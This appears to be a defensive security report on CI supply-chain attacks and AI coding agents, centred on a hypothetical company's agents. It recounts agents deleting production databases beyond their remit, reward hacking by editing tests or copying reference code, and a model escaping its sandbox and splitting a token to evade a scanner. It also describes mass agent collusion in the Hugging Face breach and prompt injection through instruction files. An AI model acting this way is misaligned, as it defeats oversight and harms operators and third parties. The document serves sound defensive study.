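Coding agents add more credentials to steal. The malware looked for tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. Using an automated account also helps a thief avoid notice. In 28 repositories of WebdriverIO, a browser-testing project, the malicious commits came from the project's own bot. At Pellbrook, a commit from Agent B at three in the morning would look normal. A thief with Agent C's credentials could deploy an unreviewed branch.

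A thief who can push to the repository could edit AGENTS.md instead of a workflow. The next agent to load the file would carry out the thief's instructions with its own credentials, even if Pellbrook had already revoked the stolen token. Anyone cleaning up after a credential theft should therefore check instruction files as well as workflows.

### Pinning actions and isolating the cache

A developer pins an action by replacing its version tag in the workflow with the full identifier of a commit. Git calculates the identifier from the commit's contents, so an attacker cannot make it point to different code. Pinning to a good commit would have protected Pellbrook from the moved tags at Trivy and actions-cool. Pinning takes little work, and Pellbrook should do it for every third-party action.

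Some limits remain:

- **The commit itself may be bad.** GitHub can serve a commit that exists only in someone's fork under the name of the original repository. ramimac (2026), in *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*, reports that Trivy's malicious release used such a commit under the name of GitHub's standard action for fetching code. Pellbrook should check that a pinned commit belongs to the action's real history, especially when an agent proposes the pin.
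- **The action may load other code.** Palo Alto Networks' *The GitHub Actions Worm* describes an attack that spreads through the actions on which other actions depend. A pin on the outer action doesn't fix the version of everything it downloads.
- **An attacker may edit the workflow.** Someone with a stolen developer credential, as in wfx-loot, can replace a pin or add a step below it.

GitHub also offers immutable releases, which are meant to stop a published version from changing. Aqua's account is poor evidence for relying on them. In one place, Aqua credits the feature with protecting the only Trivy tag that the attacker left alone, but elsewhere it says that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker based the malicious commits. GitHub's page also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them.

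Libraries need a similar control. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of each library, so a job can reject a file that has changed. The nightly release should install its libraries from a lock file and never restore the shared cache. Downloading the libraries again without a lock file would close the path from Agent A but could bring in a malicious release published that afternoon. A lock file doesn't help if the recorded version was malicious from the start, and an agent with permission to update the lock file can replace a good version with a bad one.

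### Credentials that expire

Federated credentials replace a stored cloud key with a temporary one, so the repository contains no permanent cloud key for a thief to copy. A job requests a signed token from GitHub that identifies details such as the job's repository and branch. The cloud provider compares these details with the conditions on a role and issues the temporary credential if they match.

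The protection depends on the conditions for obtaining a role. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens to create branches in private repositories. The victims' own workflows then ran on those branches and obtained AWS roles, so the roles must have accepted branches that nobody had reviewed. Pellbrook should let only the main branch's deployment workflow obtain the deployment role. The Terraform preview should use a separate role with read access.

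An hour can be long enough for an attacker to gain permanent access. The code in wfx-loot used temporary cloud sessions to create permanent keys and change trust rules. Pellbrook's deployment role should therefore not be allowed to create keys for other identities or edit the rules that control who can use the role. Some Terraform changes need such permissions, and those changes should use a separate role that a person has to activate.

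Trusted publishing applies the same idea to a package registry. Pellbrook tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish its package, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived token when it runs. This would have reduced the harm from GhostAction, which stole long-lived publishing tokens. PyPI (2025), the main registry for Python packages, reported that many of the targeted repositories had stored such tokens as GitHub secrets. It invalidated the affected tokens and saw no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI.

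Trusted publishing doesn't check whether the code inside the approved workflow is malicious. If the nightly release restored an altered library from the cache, the library could request the short-lived token and publish an attacker's package during that run. Pellbrook therefore has to isolate the cache as well. It can also split the release into a build job that has no permission to publish and a publishing job that uploads the finished file without running any of the package's code.

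### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a piece of software was built. It identifies the finished file by its checksum and names the build system and the source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for producing and checking such records. Before installing a new version, a clinic's software could check that the file came from Pellbrook's repository and release workflow.

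This check would stop an attacker who builds a package elsewhere and uploads it with a stolen publishing token, provided that the clinic's software rejects packages without a valid attestation. If a missing attestation produced only a warning that nobody reads, the check would stop few attacks.

Provenance can prove where a build came from without proving that its source was benign. In the Trivy compromise, the attacker used a real service account to start the real release automation, so an attestation could truthfully have named Trivy's repository and workflow. The attestation might still have helped investigators, because the malicious release used a commit outside the project's normal history. A clinic could detect such a release if it also required the source commit to be on the protected main branch.

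No such check would catch NVIDIA's hidden delay once a reviewer had merged it, because the right workflow would be building source from the right branch. The check could also miss an altered library restored from the cache, because the attestation might name a clean commit without recording what the build restored. Aqua has said it will add provenance attestations to future releases, which makes sense after March, but they will be of little use without reviewed source and a clean build.

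### Limiting outbound traffic

Stolen credentials have to leave the runner before an attacker can use them elsewhere. Pellbrook can restrict each job to an allowlist of the addresses it needs. Sharma notes that the attacks in the hackerbot-claw campaign relied on connections to one outside domain, which such a list would have blocked. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool for this, but the argument applies to any product that enforces the list. Blocking known malicious addresses is much weaker, because attackers can change them. Newer versions of wfx-loot, for instance, sent data through the messaging service Telegram.

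Pellbrook's jobs still have to contact GitHub, where an attacker can also put stolen data. The Gheist attackers printed secrets into workflow logs in an encoded form that GitHub's masking did not recognise, then downloaded the logs through GitHub's interface. The Trivy malware could fall back on creating a public repository in the victim's account and uploading the data there. An agent's job also has to contact its model vendor, where the attacker may have an account that could receive stolen data.

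The filter should run outside the job's machine where possible. Aqua notes that GitHub's Linux runners allow administrator commands without a password, so malicious code could try to switch off a filter on the same machine. DNS lookups need limits too, since the Mozilla demonstration fetched its code through them. A short list of allowed addresses is practical for the nightly release because the job does nearly the same work every night. Agent A is harder to restrict while it tests bug reports from strangers, because a report may require a download from an address that nobody at Pellbrook expected.

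## Agents with more permission than the task needs

An agent with more permission than its task needs can do serious damage even if no one steals its credentials or plants malicious instructions in an issue. Agents misread alerts, confuse the live system with a test copy and delete resources that are still in use. If the agent's credential can't reach the live database, a mistaken command to delete it fails with an error message.

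### Three deletions that nobody intended

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service that provides a coding agent and hosts the finished product. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the contents of his live database. Development and production shared one database, and the agent had write access to it. Replit then began to separate the development and production databases.

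Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, and nothing in the system enforced it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions an email agent with the same weakness. A safety researcher had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The platform's operator, alexeyondata, gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving another website to AWS and added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but combining them saved about $5 to $10 a month. His new computer didn't have the Terraform state file, so Terraform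 had no record of the existing servers and began to create duplicates.

He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file from his previous computer, and the agent put it in place of the current one without his noticing. The agent then said that Terraform's destroy command would be a cleaner way to finish. He let the command run, and it deleted everything listed in the old file, including the database and its automatic snapshots. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

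Removing a few duplicates didn't require permission to delete the production database. The agent had that permission because it ran commands with the operator's AWS access and could replace the state file. The operator was watching, but each step looked reasonable at the time.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment when it used an API token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains,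 and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway later helped to recover the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *railway api* page.

The backups disappeared with the database at both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Pellbrook should therefore keep a copy of the patients' appointments in a separate cloud account that neither Agent C nor the deployment role can reach, and should test that copy. Since the deletion, alexeyondata has used an automated job to restore each night's backup to a new database and run a query on it.

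These three accounts are public because the people affected chose to share them. They show how accidental deletions happen, but not how often.

### What the measurements count

The widely cited figure that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too much permission comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. At the time, GitHub gave each workflow's token write access to the repository unless the workflow file set narrower permissions. Only about 900 files contained a permissions setting, and the researchers counted the rest as over-privileged.

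The researchers didn't check what access each workflow needed. Their sample included only repositories with at least one workflow that changed the repository or used GitHub's API, so some of the workflows they counted must have needed write access. The 99.8% figure shows that almost nobody had changed a permissive default, but it doesn't show that all those workflows could have done their work with read access.

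GitHub made read access the default for workflows in new organisations and personal repositories in 2023, but existing ones kept their setting. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows don't declare any permissions. The paper treats all of these as having write access, but some may have only read access under the newer default. Pellbrook needs to check its own default, and should declare permissions in every workflow so that none depend on it.

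A declaration still covers a whole job, so every step receives the same permissions. *Granite* (2025) counts a job as over-privileged if any step receives a permission that only another step needs. By this test, a job can be over-privileged even if it needs every permission its token has. Agent A's triage job would be over-privileged if it contained a step that only fetched code, because that step would also receive permission to write comments.

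*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined over-privileged actions in skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent a new ability. An action counted as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or the agent could complete the task without it. One skill was meant to chart a user's working hours from local records, but it also sent the report to an outside Telegram account and collected the computer's command history. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) contained at least one over-privileged action. The count includes both malicious and careless skills.

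Even when every permission has a use, an agent may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. For a question about a calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open emails and files. The low-privilege tools first returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. They counted a scenario against the model if it used a high-privilege tool while it still had a low-privilege one to try.

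Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks, the closest match to Agent C's work, were among the worst. The rate on those tasks was 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

GPT-5.2 used high-privilege tools more often after tool failures. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one failed tool in 13, and after two failed tools in 35. An operations agent usually runs because something has failed, so Agent C will often be in this situation.

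The real rate of unnecessary use may be higher. As Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, the benchmark stops counting unnecessary use once the model has tried every low-privilege tool, although a second attempt at any of them would have succeeded. They repeated the scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the labels' content.

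On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a high-privilege tool until the others had failed. Adding an instruction to prefer low privileges worked better. In the largest gain, the share of scenarios one model completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Pellbrook could add such labels to Agent C's tools in an afternoon, but removing unneeded permissions is more reliable because an agent can ignore a label.

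### Sizing an agent's permissions

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far common practice can be from this. A coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of personal token can have about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

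Pellbrook can work out what an agent needs in five steps:

1. List the operations in the agent's task, without looking at the permissions it has now.
2. Find the narrowest permission that allows each operation, on the fewest resources.
3. Set a time after which each credential expires.
4. Give the agent its own identity instead of a developer's login.
5. After a trial period, remove the permissions that the logs show it hasn't used.

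Agent C restarts booking servers, changes how many are running, redeploys approved versions and proposes lasting changes in Terraform, but its tasks don't include deleting anything.

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A developer's permanent token, with everything she may do there | Its own identity and a one-hour token that can push branches and open pull requests |
| Workflow | Can start any workflow from any branch, cancel runs and delete their logs | Can ask a small service to redeploy the main branch |
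| Terraform state | No direct access, but a branch it deploys can read and change the state | None; a planning job sends it a list of proposed changes |
| Cloud | A role that is always available, for restarts, capacity changes and a few access rules | One hour of access after an alert, to restart booking servers and set capacity within fixed limits |

The narrowest permission a platform offers may still allow more than the task needs. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent start a workflow also lets it cancel runs and delete their logs. Pellbrook therefore moves this permission from Agent C to a small service that accepts only requests to redeploy the main branch. Agent C's effective authority no longer includes the whole deployment role, because it can't deploy an unreviewed branch.

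Repository access is easy to make temporary. A GitHub App, an identity that GitHub provides for software, can obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter limits for more powerful access, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, though they haven't tested their proposal. A time limit mainly protects against a stolen or forgotten credential. It wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Where a permission could cause irreversible damage, Parkinson and colleagues propose withholding it or requiring approval for each use.

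Once Agent C has its own identity, its access no longer changes when a developer changes jobs, and its actions no longer appear in the logs under her name. The log should also record which alert or person started each task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to the person who delegated it, and a shared login makes this impossible.

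Logs usually show a lot of unused access. One vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Pellbrook's logs show that Agent C hasn't changed an access rule in six months, so it loses permission to change them directly and proposes changes in Terraform instead.

It is less safe to infer that the task needs every permission that appears in the logs, because agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Pellbrook therefore has to compare the logs with the list from the first step. It also has to make sure that the trial period includes rare events, such as the monthly restart after security updates, or it will remove permissions that Agent C will need.

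### Letting the agent propose and another job write

Agent C can be useful without being able to make every change itself. It can read the system and propose changes, which a separate job checks and carries out.

According to GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in a job with a read-only repository token. In the workflow's settings, developers list the kinds of change the agent may request, such as opening an issue or adding a comment, and can cap the number of each. To make a change, the agent writes a structured request, which the job saves. A second job scans the agent's output for signs of an attack or a leaked secret. If it finds none, a third job with a write token carries out the request. The agent never has that token, so it can't make a kind of change that the developers didn't list.

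Pellbrook can handle Agent C's Terraform changes in a similar way:

1. Agent C edits the files on a branch and opens a pull request.
2. A planning job, with a cloud role that can only read, has Terraform work out what would change in the live account.
3. A script checks the plan. It rejects any plan that deletes or replaces a database, removes a backup or widens a role.
4. After a merge and deployment approval, the deployment job produces and checks a fresh plan from the main branch, then applies exactly that plan.

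The check in the third step would have blocked the DataTalks.Club deletion, regardless of the agent's intentions, because the plan would have listed the database. For restarts and capacity changes, Pellbrook could route Agent C's requests through the service that already handles redeployments, so that the service holds the cloud permissions instead of the agent.

To keep the jobs separate in practice, the checking script must come from the main branch and must not load anything that Agent C wrote except the plan. Otherwise Pellbrook would repeat the mistake that Meged found in OpenAI's repository.

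Planning also carries risk, because a Terraform configuration can specify a program that Terraform runs while preparing the plan. That program could read the passwords in the state file. Before planning starts, Pellbrook should reject configurations that use this feature. It should also limit the planning job's outbound connections.

The checks block only requests that break a rule, and Pellbrook can't write a rule for every mistake. For example, Agent C might misread an alert and request two booking servers on a Monday morning when the clinics need six. That request is in the right form and may be within the limits. Pellbrook can block this request by setting the minimum at four.

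### What a sandbox can contain

Many coding agents now include a sandbox, usually a container or virtual machine with access to selected files and network addresses. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, it deletes a copy. Yan notes that Codex combines an operating-system sandbox with approval settings and fixed rules, and that Claude Code offers a similar combination.

For agents on developers' laptops, a sandbox is one of the most useful controls Pellbrook has. A container without a cloud login guards against both accidents and malicious commits, because destroy commands fail without a credential. The container should hold only a copy of the repository and the tools for running tests. Developers can easily undo this protection by giving the container access to their whole home folder or to the program that controls other containers on the machine, either of which gives the agent a way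 out of the container.

A sandbox protects much less once a task needs a real credential. The DataTalks.Club agent needed access to AWS because its job was to move a website there. Even a fully isolated container would not have stopped it from using that access to destroy the database. Restricting network addresses wouldn't have helped, because requests to create and delete a server can go to the same address. A sandbox therefore adds little to Agent C's safety, and the limits on its cloud role matter far more.

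Files can also leave the sandbox and run somewhere else. If an agent writes a faulty clean-up script and a developer later runs it from her own terminal, the script has all her permissions.

A separate cloud account can isolate an agent's infrastructure work, much as a container isolates its work on files. After the deletion, alexeyondata was considering separate accounts for development and production. Pellbrook could let an agent create and destroy resources freely in a test account, as long as that account holds only invented patient records and no credential for the live account. The agent could then try a Terraform change before proposing it. The test account won't match production exactly, so a change that works there can still fail in production.

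### What tight permissions cost

Agent C could previously repair an outage at night by deploying a new Terraform change from its own branch. Now an engineer has to wake up and approve the change, so the clinics may wait longer for their appointments. Pellbrook accepts this delay because it stores patients' appointments in the same account. A company with frequent outages and little to lose from a bad deployment might reasonably let the agent deploy without approval.

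The usual compromise is to start with narrow permissions and have the agent ask for more, but people get used to saying yes. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Parkinson and colleagues cite as a weakness of this approach. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve prompts that often are unlikely to read each one closely.

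Permissions that change with the task could avoid some of these prompts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the idea on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. It measured the reduction in exposure compared with an agent that held all 15, giving more weight to the more dangerous permissions. Limiting each agent to what its department might need reduced exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

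However, 21% of the tasks lost a permission they needed. The 84.4% exposure figure counts those wrongly removed permissions as successes, so it overstates the benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role, withheld a necessary permission from only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones more often. Neither model met the standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiments, which included blocking fewer than 10% of tasks. The method also depends on a trustworthy task description, which an attacker may be able to influence.

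Wu and colleagues better balanced limiting privileges with completing tasks by rewriting agents' skills. They ran each skill on generated tasks, removed one suspicious action at a time and checked whether the task still succeeded. They then rewrote the skills so that those actions ran only when a task needed them. This cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and agents could still complete every task in the evaluation. The method takes more preparation than reading a task description, and it only works for behaviour that appears in the skill files or during the trial runs.

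Agent C has only four kinds of task, so Pellbrook can use a fixed table to assign permissions for each type of alert and doesn't need a model to predict them. If a server stops responding, for instance, Agent C receives permission only to restart that server. Text inside the alert can't change the table, though it might still mislead the agent about how to use the permission.

Users can also set rules in advance. Yan tested three methods on 113 people who had no professional software background. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on a model to review each one, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. All three groups supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

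The written rules blocked the smallest share of the unrequested activity, 20.1 percentage points less than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model's review. They reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the action came up. The rules were seldom too permissive. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

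Yan's participants were supervising emails and purchases, and the three methods differed in several ways at once, so the results may not carry over to engineers with a deployment pipeline. Still, the large number of "ask" rules suggests that Pellbrook should decide as many cases as possible in advance when it writes rules for Agent C. It can let the agent restart booking servers without a prompt and make it impossible for the agent to delete a database. If "ask" covers only a few unusual changes, the engineer on duty is more likely to notice when one is wrong.

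## Agents that pursue goals their operators did not set

A Pellbrook developer asks Agent B to fix appointment reminders that go out an hour late after the clocks change. Agent B's pull request passes every test, but it includes an edit that makes one test expect the late time. Agent B may have misread the test and taken the late time to be correct. The developer may have passed on a false diagnosis that an outsider planted in an issue. Or Agent B may have failed to find a fix and changed the test because that was the easiest way left to make it pass.

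Only the last explanation is misalignment, which means that an agent pursues goals or uses means its operators did not intend, with no outsider steering it. The agent need not be malicious. OpenAI similarly describes agents in a July 2026 incident as taking actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent that makes an error has the right goal but the wrong information, so telling it the correct reminder time would help. An injected agent follows an outsider's goal, so blocking the outsider's text would help. Neither remedy works on an agent that has the right information and edits the test anyway.

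It is sometimes unclear whether an agent disobeyed an instruction or lost track of it. Replit's agent, for example, deleted Lemkin's database after he had told it to stop making changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them within bounds. Pellbrook can limit the damage in either case without knowing the cause.

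### Three grades

| Grade | Example at Pellbrook | Seen in deployment | Seen in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a check by weakening it | Agent B changes a test to expect the bug | Likely, but the measurements below come from tests | Yes, often on hard tasks |
| Exceeding the authorised scope to finish a task | Agent C finds a developer's token on a server and uses it for a repair | Yes, in limited internal use at OpenAI | Yes, including attacks on real organisations |
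| Deliberate sabotage | Agent B hides a flaw in order to harm Pellbrook | No confirmed case in the incidents below | No confirmed case in a study of four models |

Agents learn to weaken checks partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its work. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library it could test but not read. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the library, copied the original and submitted the copy. The check accepted it, so training reinforced the behaviour. According to OpenAI, reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models.

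*Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. That rate is for hard evaluation tasks, not ordinary bug fixes. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents it analysed involved deception, and five could have fooled a user who looked closely. It also cites an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) describing an agent that widened a confidence interval to make a cheated result look plausible.

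### Exceeding the scope to finish a task

OpenAI told a model built for long runs to post its results only to Slack. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The benchmark's instructions are to submit results as a GitHub pull request. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request on the public repository.

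The conflicting instructions make this a borderline case, but they don't explain why the model worked around a sandbox that blocked external access. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it, and several used the method in their own entries. If one of Pellbrook's agents published a secret this way, closing the pull request would not make it secret again.

In another case, a scanner blocked the same model's work because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, joined them when the program ran, and told the user that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole run, because each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned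 actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity, including one in which the model logged in to other machines without a good reason.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to produce a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It had also left out the system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its products. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

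The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, where they found credentials that other people had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started a CI workflow that ran their code. The change was never merged or released.

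An agent altered a cache inside OpenAI's network so that a request for a trusted container image could have returned the agent's image instead. OpenAI found no sign that any job ran the agent's image. The method resembles the path from Agent A's shell through the build cache to Pellbrook's nightly release, but no outsider had suggested it to the agent in OpenAI's network.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

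In the transcripts, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent was exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things", which may be fair.

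OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. These agents had already found a shortcut to the right answers, but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers. The attack therefore resulted partly from a mistaken expectation, and nobody planning Pellbrook's controls could have predicted it by considering the agents' goals.

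The conditions that led to the attack are more useful for planning. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. Pellbrook can therefore give each agent a time limit and an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. Agent C needs this most, because it works at night on faults that its permitted repairs may not fix. These measures make misbehaviour less likely but don't block it.

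METR's account covers about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they found unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR says it has marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) identified 19 unsanctioned actions during a cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the actions affected real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI says its model was involved in two of the 19. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet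 access.

One of these incidents closely matches Pellbrook's concerns. As Willison describes it, an agent submitted a pull request containing a hidden prompt injection, and a second agent then posed as a reviewer who had checked the code. A commentator in SecurityBrief UK points out that the attack failed because a person noticed the bad code and refused it, and that no technical barrier was in place to stop it if that person had missed it.

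OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has shown similar behaviour. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports attempted attacks of this kind, and scope violations and monitoring gaps that independent tests found. A company that moves to a more capable model can't assume that the new model will stay within its scope.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. One complication is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment as low. That rating may help Pellbrook choose a model, but it can't account for Pellbrook's cloud role or review rules.

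### Sabotage

An agent engaged in sabotage would try to harm Pellbrook while appearing to do its job, for example by hiding a flaw in the code that protects patients' appointments. Nexairi summarises an AISI study in which four models worked on AI safety research. AISI confirmed no case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused tasks. The study covered only one kind of work, and the models' developers have since replaced them.

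The Hugging Face agents deceived their victim and attacked OpenAI's own systems, but METR traced their aims to passing a test. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to answer this, and to establish which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded. Pellbrook can check whether any incident report a vendor publishes answers the same questions.

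Deliberate sabotage of an operator's code is still hypothetical on this evidence. Whether an agent hides a flaw to pass a test or to harm the clinics matters less to a reviewer than to a researcher, because the flawed lines can be the same in both cases.

### How a misaligned agent differs from an intruder

Unlike an intruder, a misaligned agent starts with valid credentials. In May, two months before the breach, OpenAI's agents were able to leave messages for one another without breaking in, because OpenAI had issued them all a shared credential for the package service. An alarm that looks for stolen logins would not detect Agent C misusing its own login.

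Agent B has also read the tests, the workflow files and AGENTS.md, so it has the information to work out which checks a change must pass. If it can read the script that checks Terraform plans, it can also find cases the script doesn't cover.

Many copies of an agent can run at once with the same model and instruction file, so if one is inclined to take a shortcut, the others may be too. They can also influence each other. OpenAI's agents used folder names in the package service as a message board, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results could help the others.

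At Pellbrook, copies of an agent could leave messages for each other in branches, issue comments or the build cache. An agent should treat text from another copy as untrusted, even though no outsider wrote it. Limits also have to cover all copies together, because if each copy of Agent C may restart three servers an hour, four copies may restart twelve.

### When the reviewer shares the author's errors

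A company may use one agent to review another agent's pull requests. If both run on the same model, the reviewer may accept the author's bad reasoning for the same reasons the author did.

Suppose that 2% of Agent B's changes are harmful and that a reviewing agent misses 10% of harmful changes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so two changes in 1,000 are harmful and get through. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of the harmful changes that its own model writes, the rate rises to 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or twelve in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's average score can be misleading. Pellbrook needs to know how often the reviewer misses Agent B's errors in particular.

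During its investigation, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent opened the malicious draft pull request at Hugging Face and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, and that agent replied that Sol may have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either analysis agent was lying.

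This evidence is anecdotal. Most of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model, so the author and the reviewer may have been related models rather than the same one. A model from another company might have made the same mistake. Still, the case is a good reason not to count two copies of one model as two approvals. Pellbrook can have a person or another vendor's model review Agent B's work, and show that reviewer the changed lines before Agent B's description of them.

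### Modelling the worst case

Pellbrook can't reliably find out what an agent will aim for, and the Hugging Face agents' mistaken belief about the scorer shows how odd the aim may be. It is more practical to assume that the agent will use its whole effective authority as badly as possible, and then see which controls still work:

1. Take the agent's effective authority from the map.
2. For each asset within it, write down the worst result the agent could cause.
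3. List the controls that stand between the agent and that result.
4. Cross out every control that relies on the agent's cooperation or that the agent can change.
5. If no control remains, remove a permission or add a control.

A control survives the fourth step if nothing in the agent's effective authority (E(a) in the map) lets the agent alter the control or switch it off, and if the control works whatever the agent writes or reports.

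Agent C has much narrower permissions than it started with. At worst, it could keep restarting booking servers, hold capacity at the four-server minimum on a busy morning, or propose a harmful Terraform change that looks routine.

| Control on Agent C | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A line in AGENTS.md against needless restarts | No | Agent C has to choose to follow it |
| Labels that mark the more powerful tools | No | Agent C can ignore them |
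| Agent C's own summary of its work | No | Agent C writes it |
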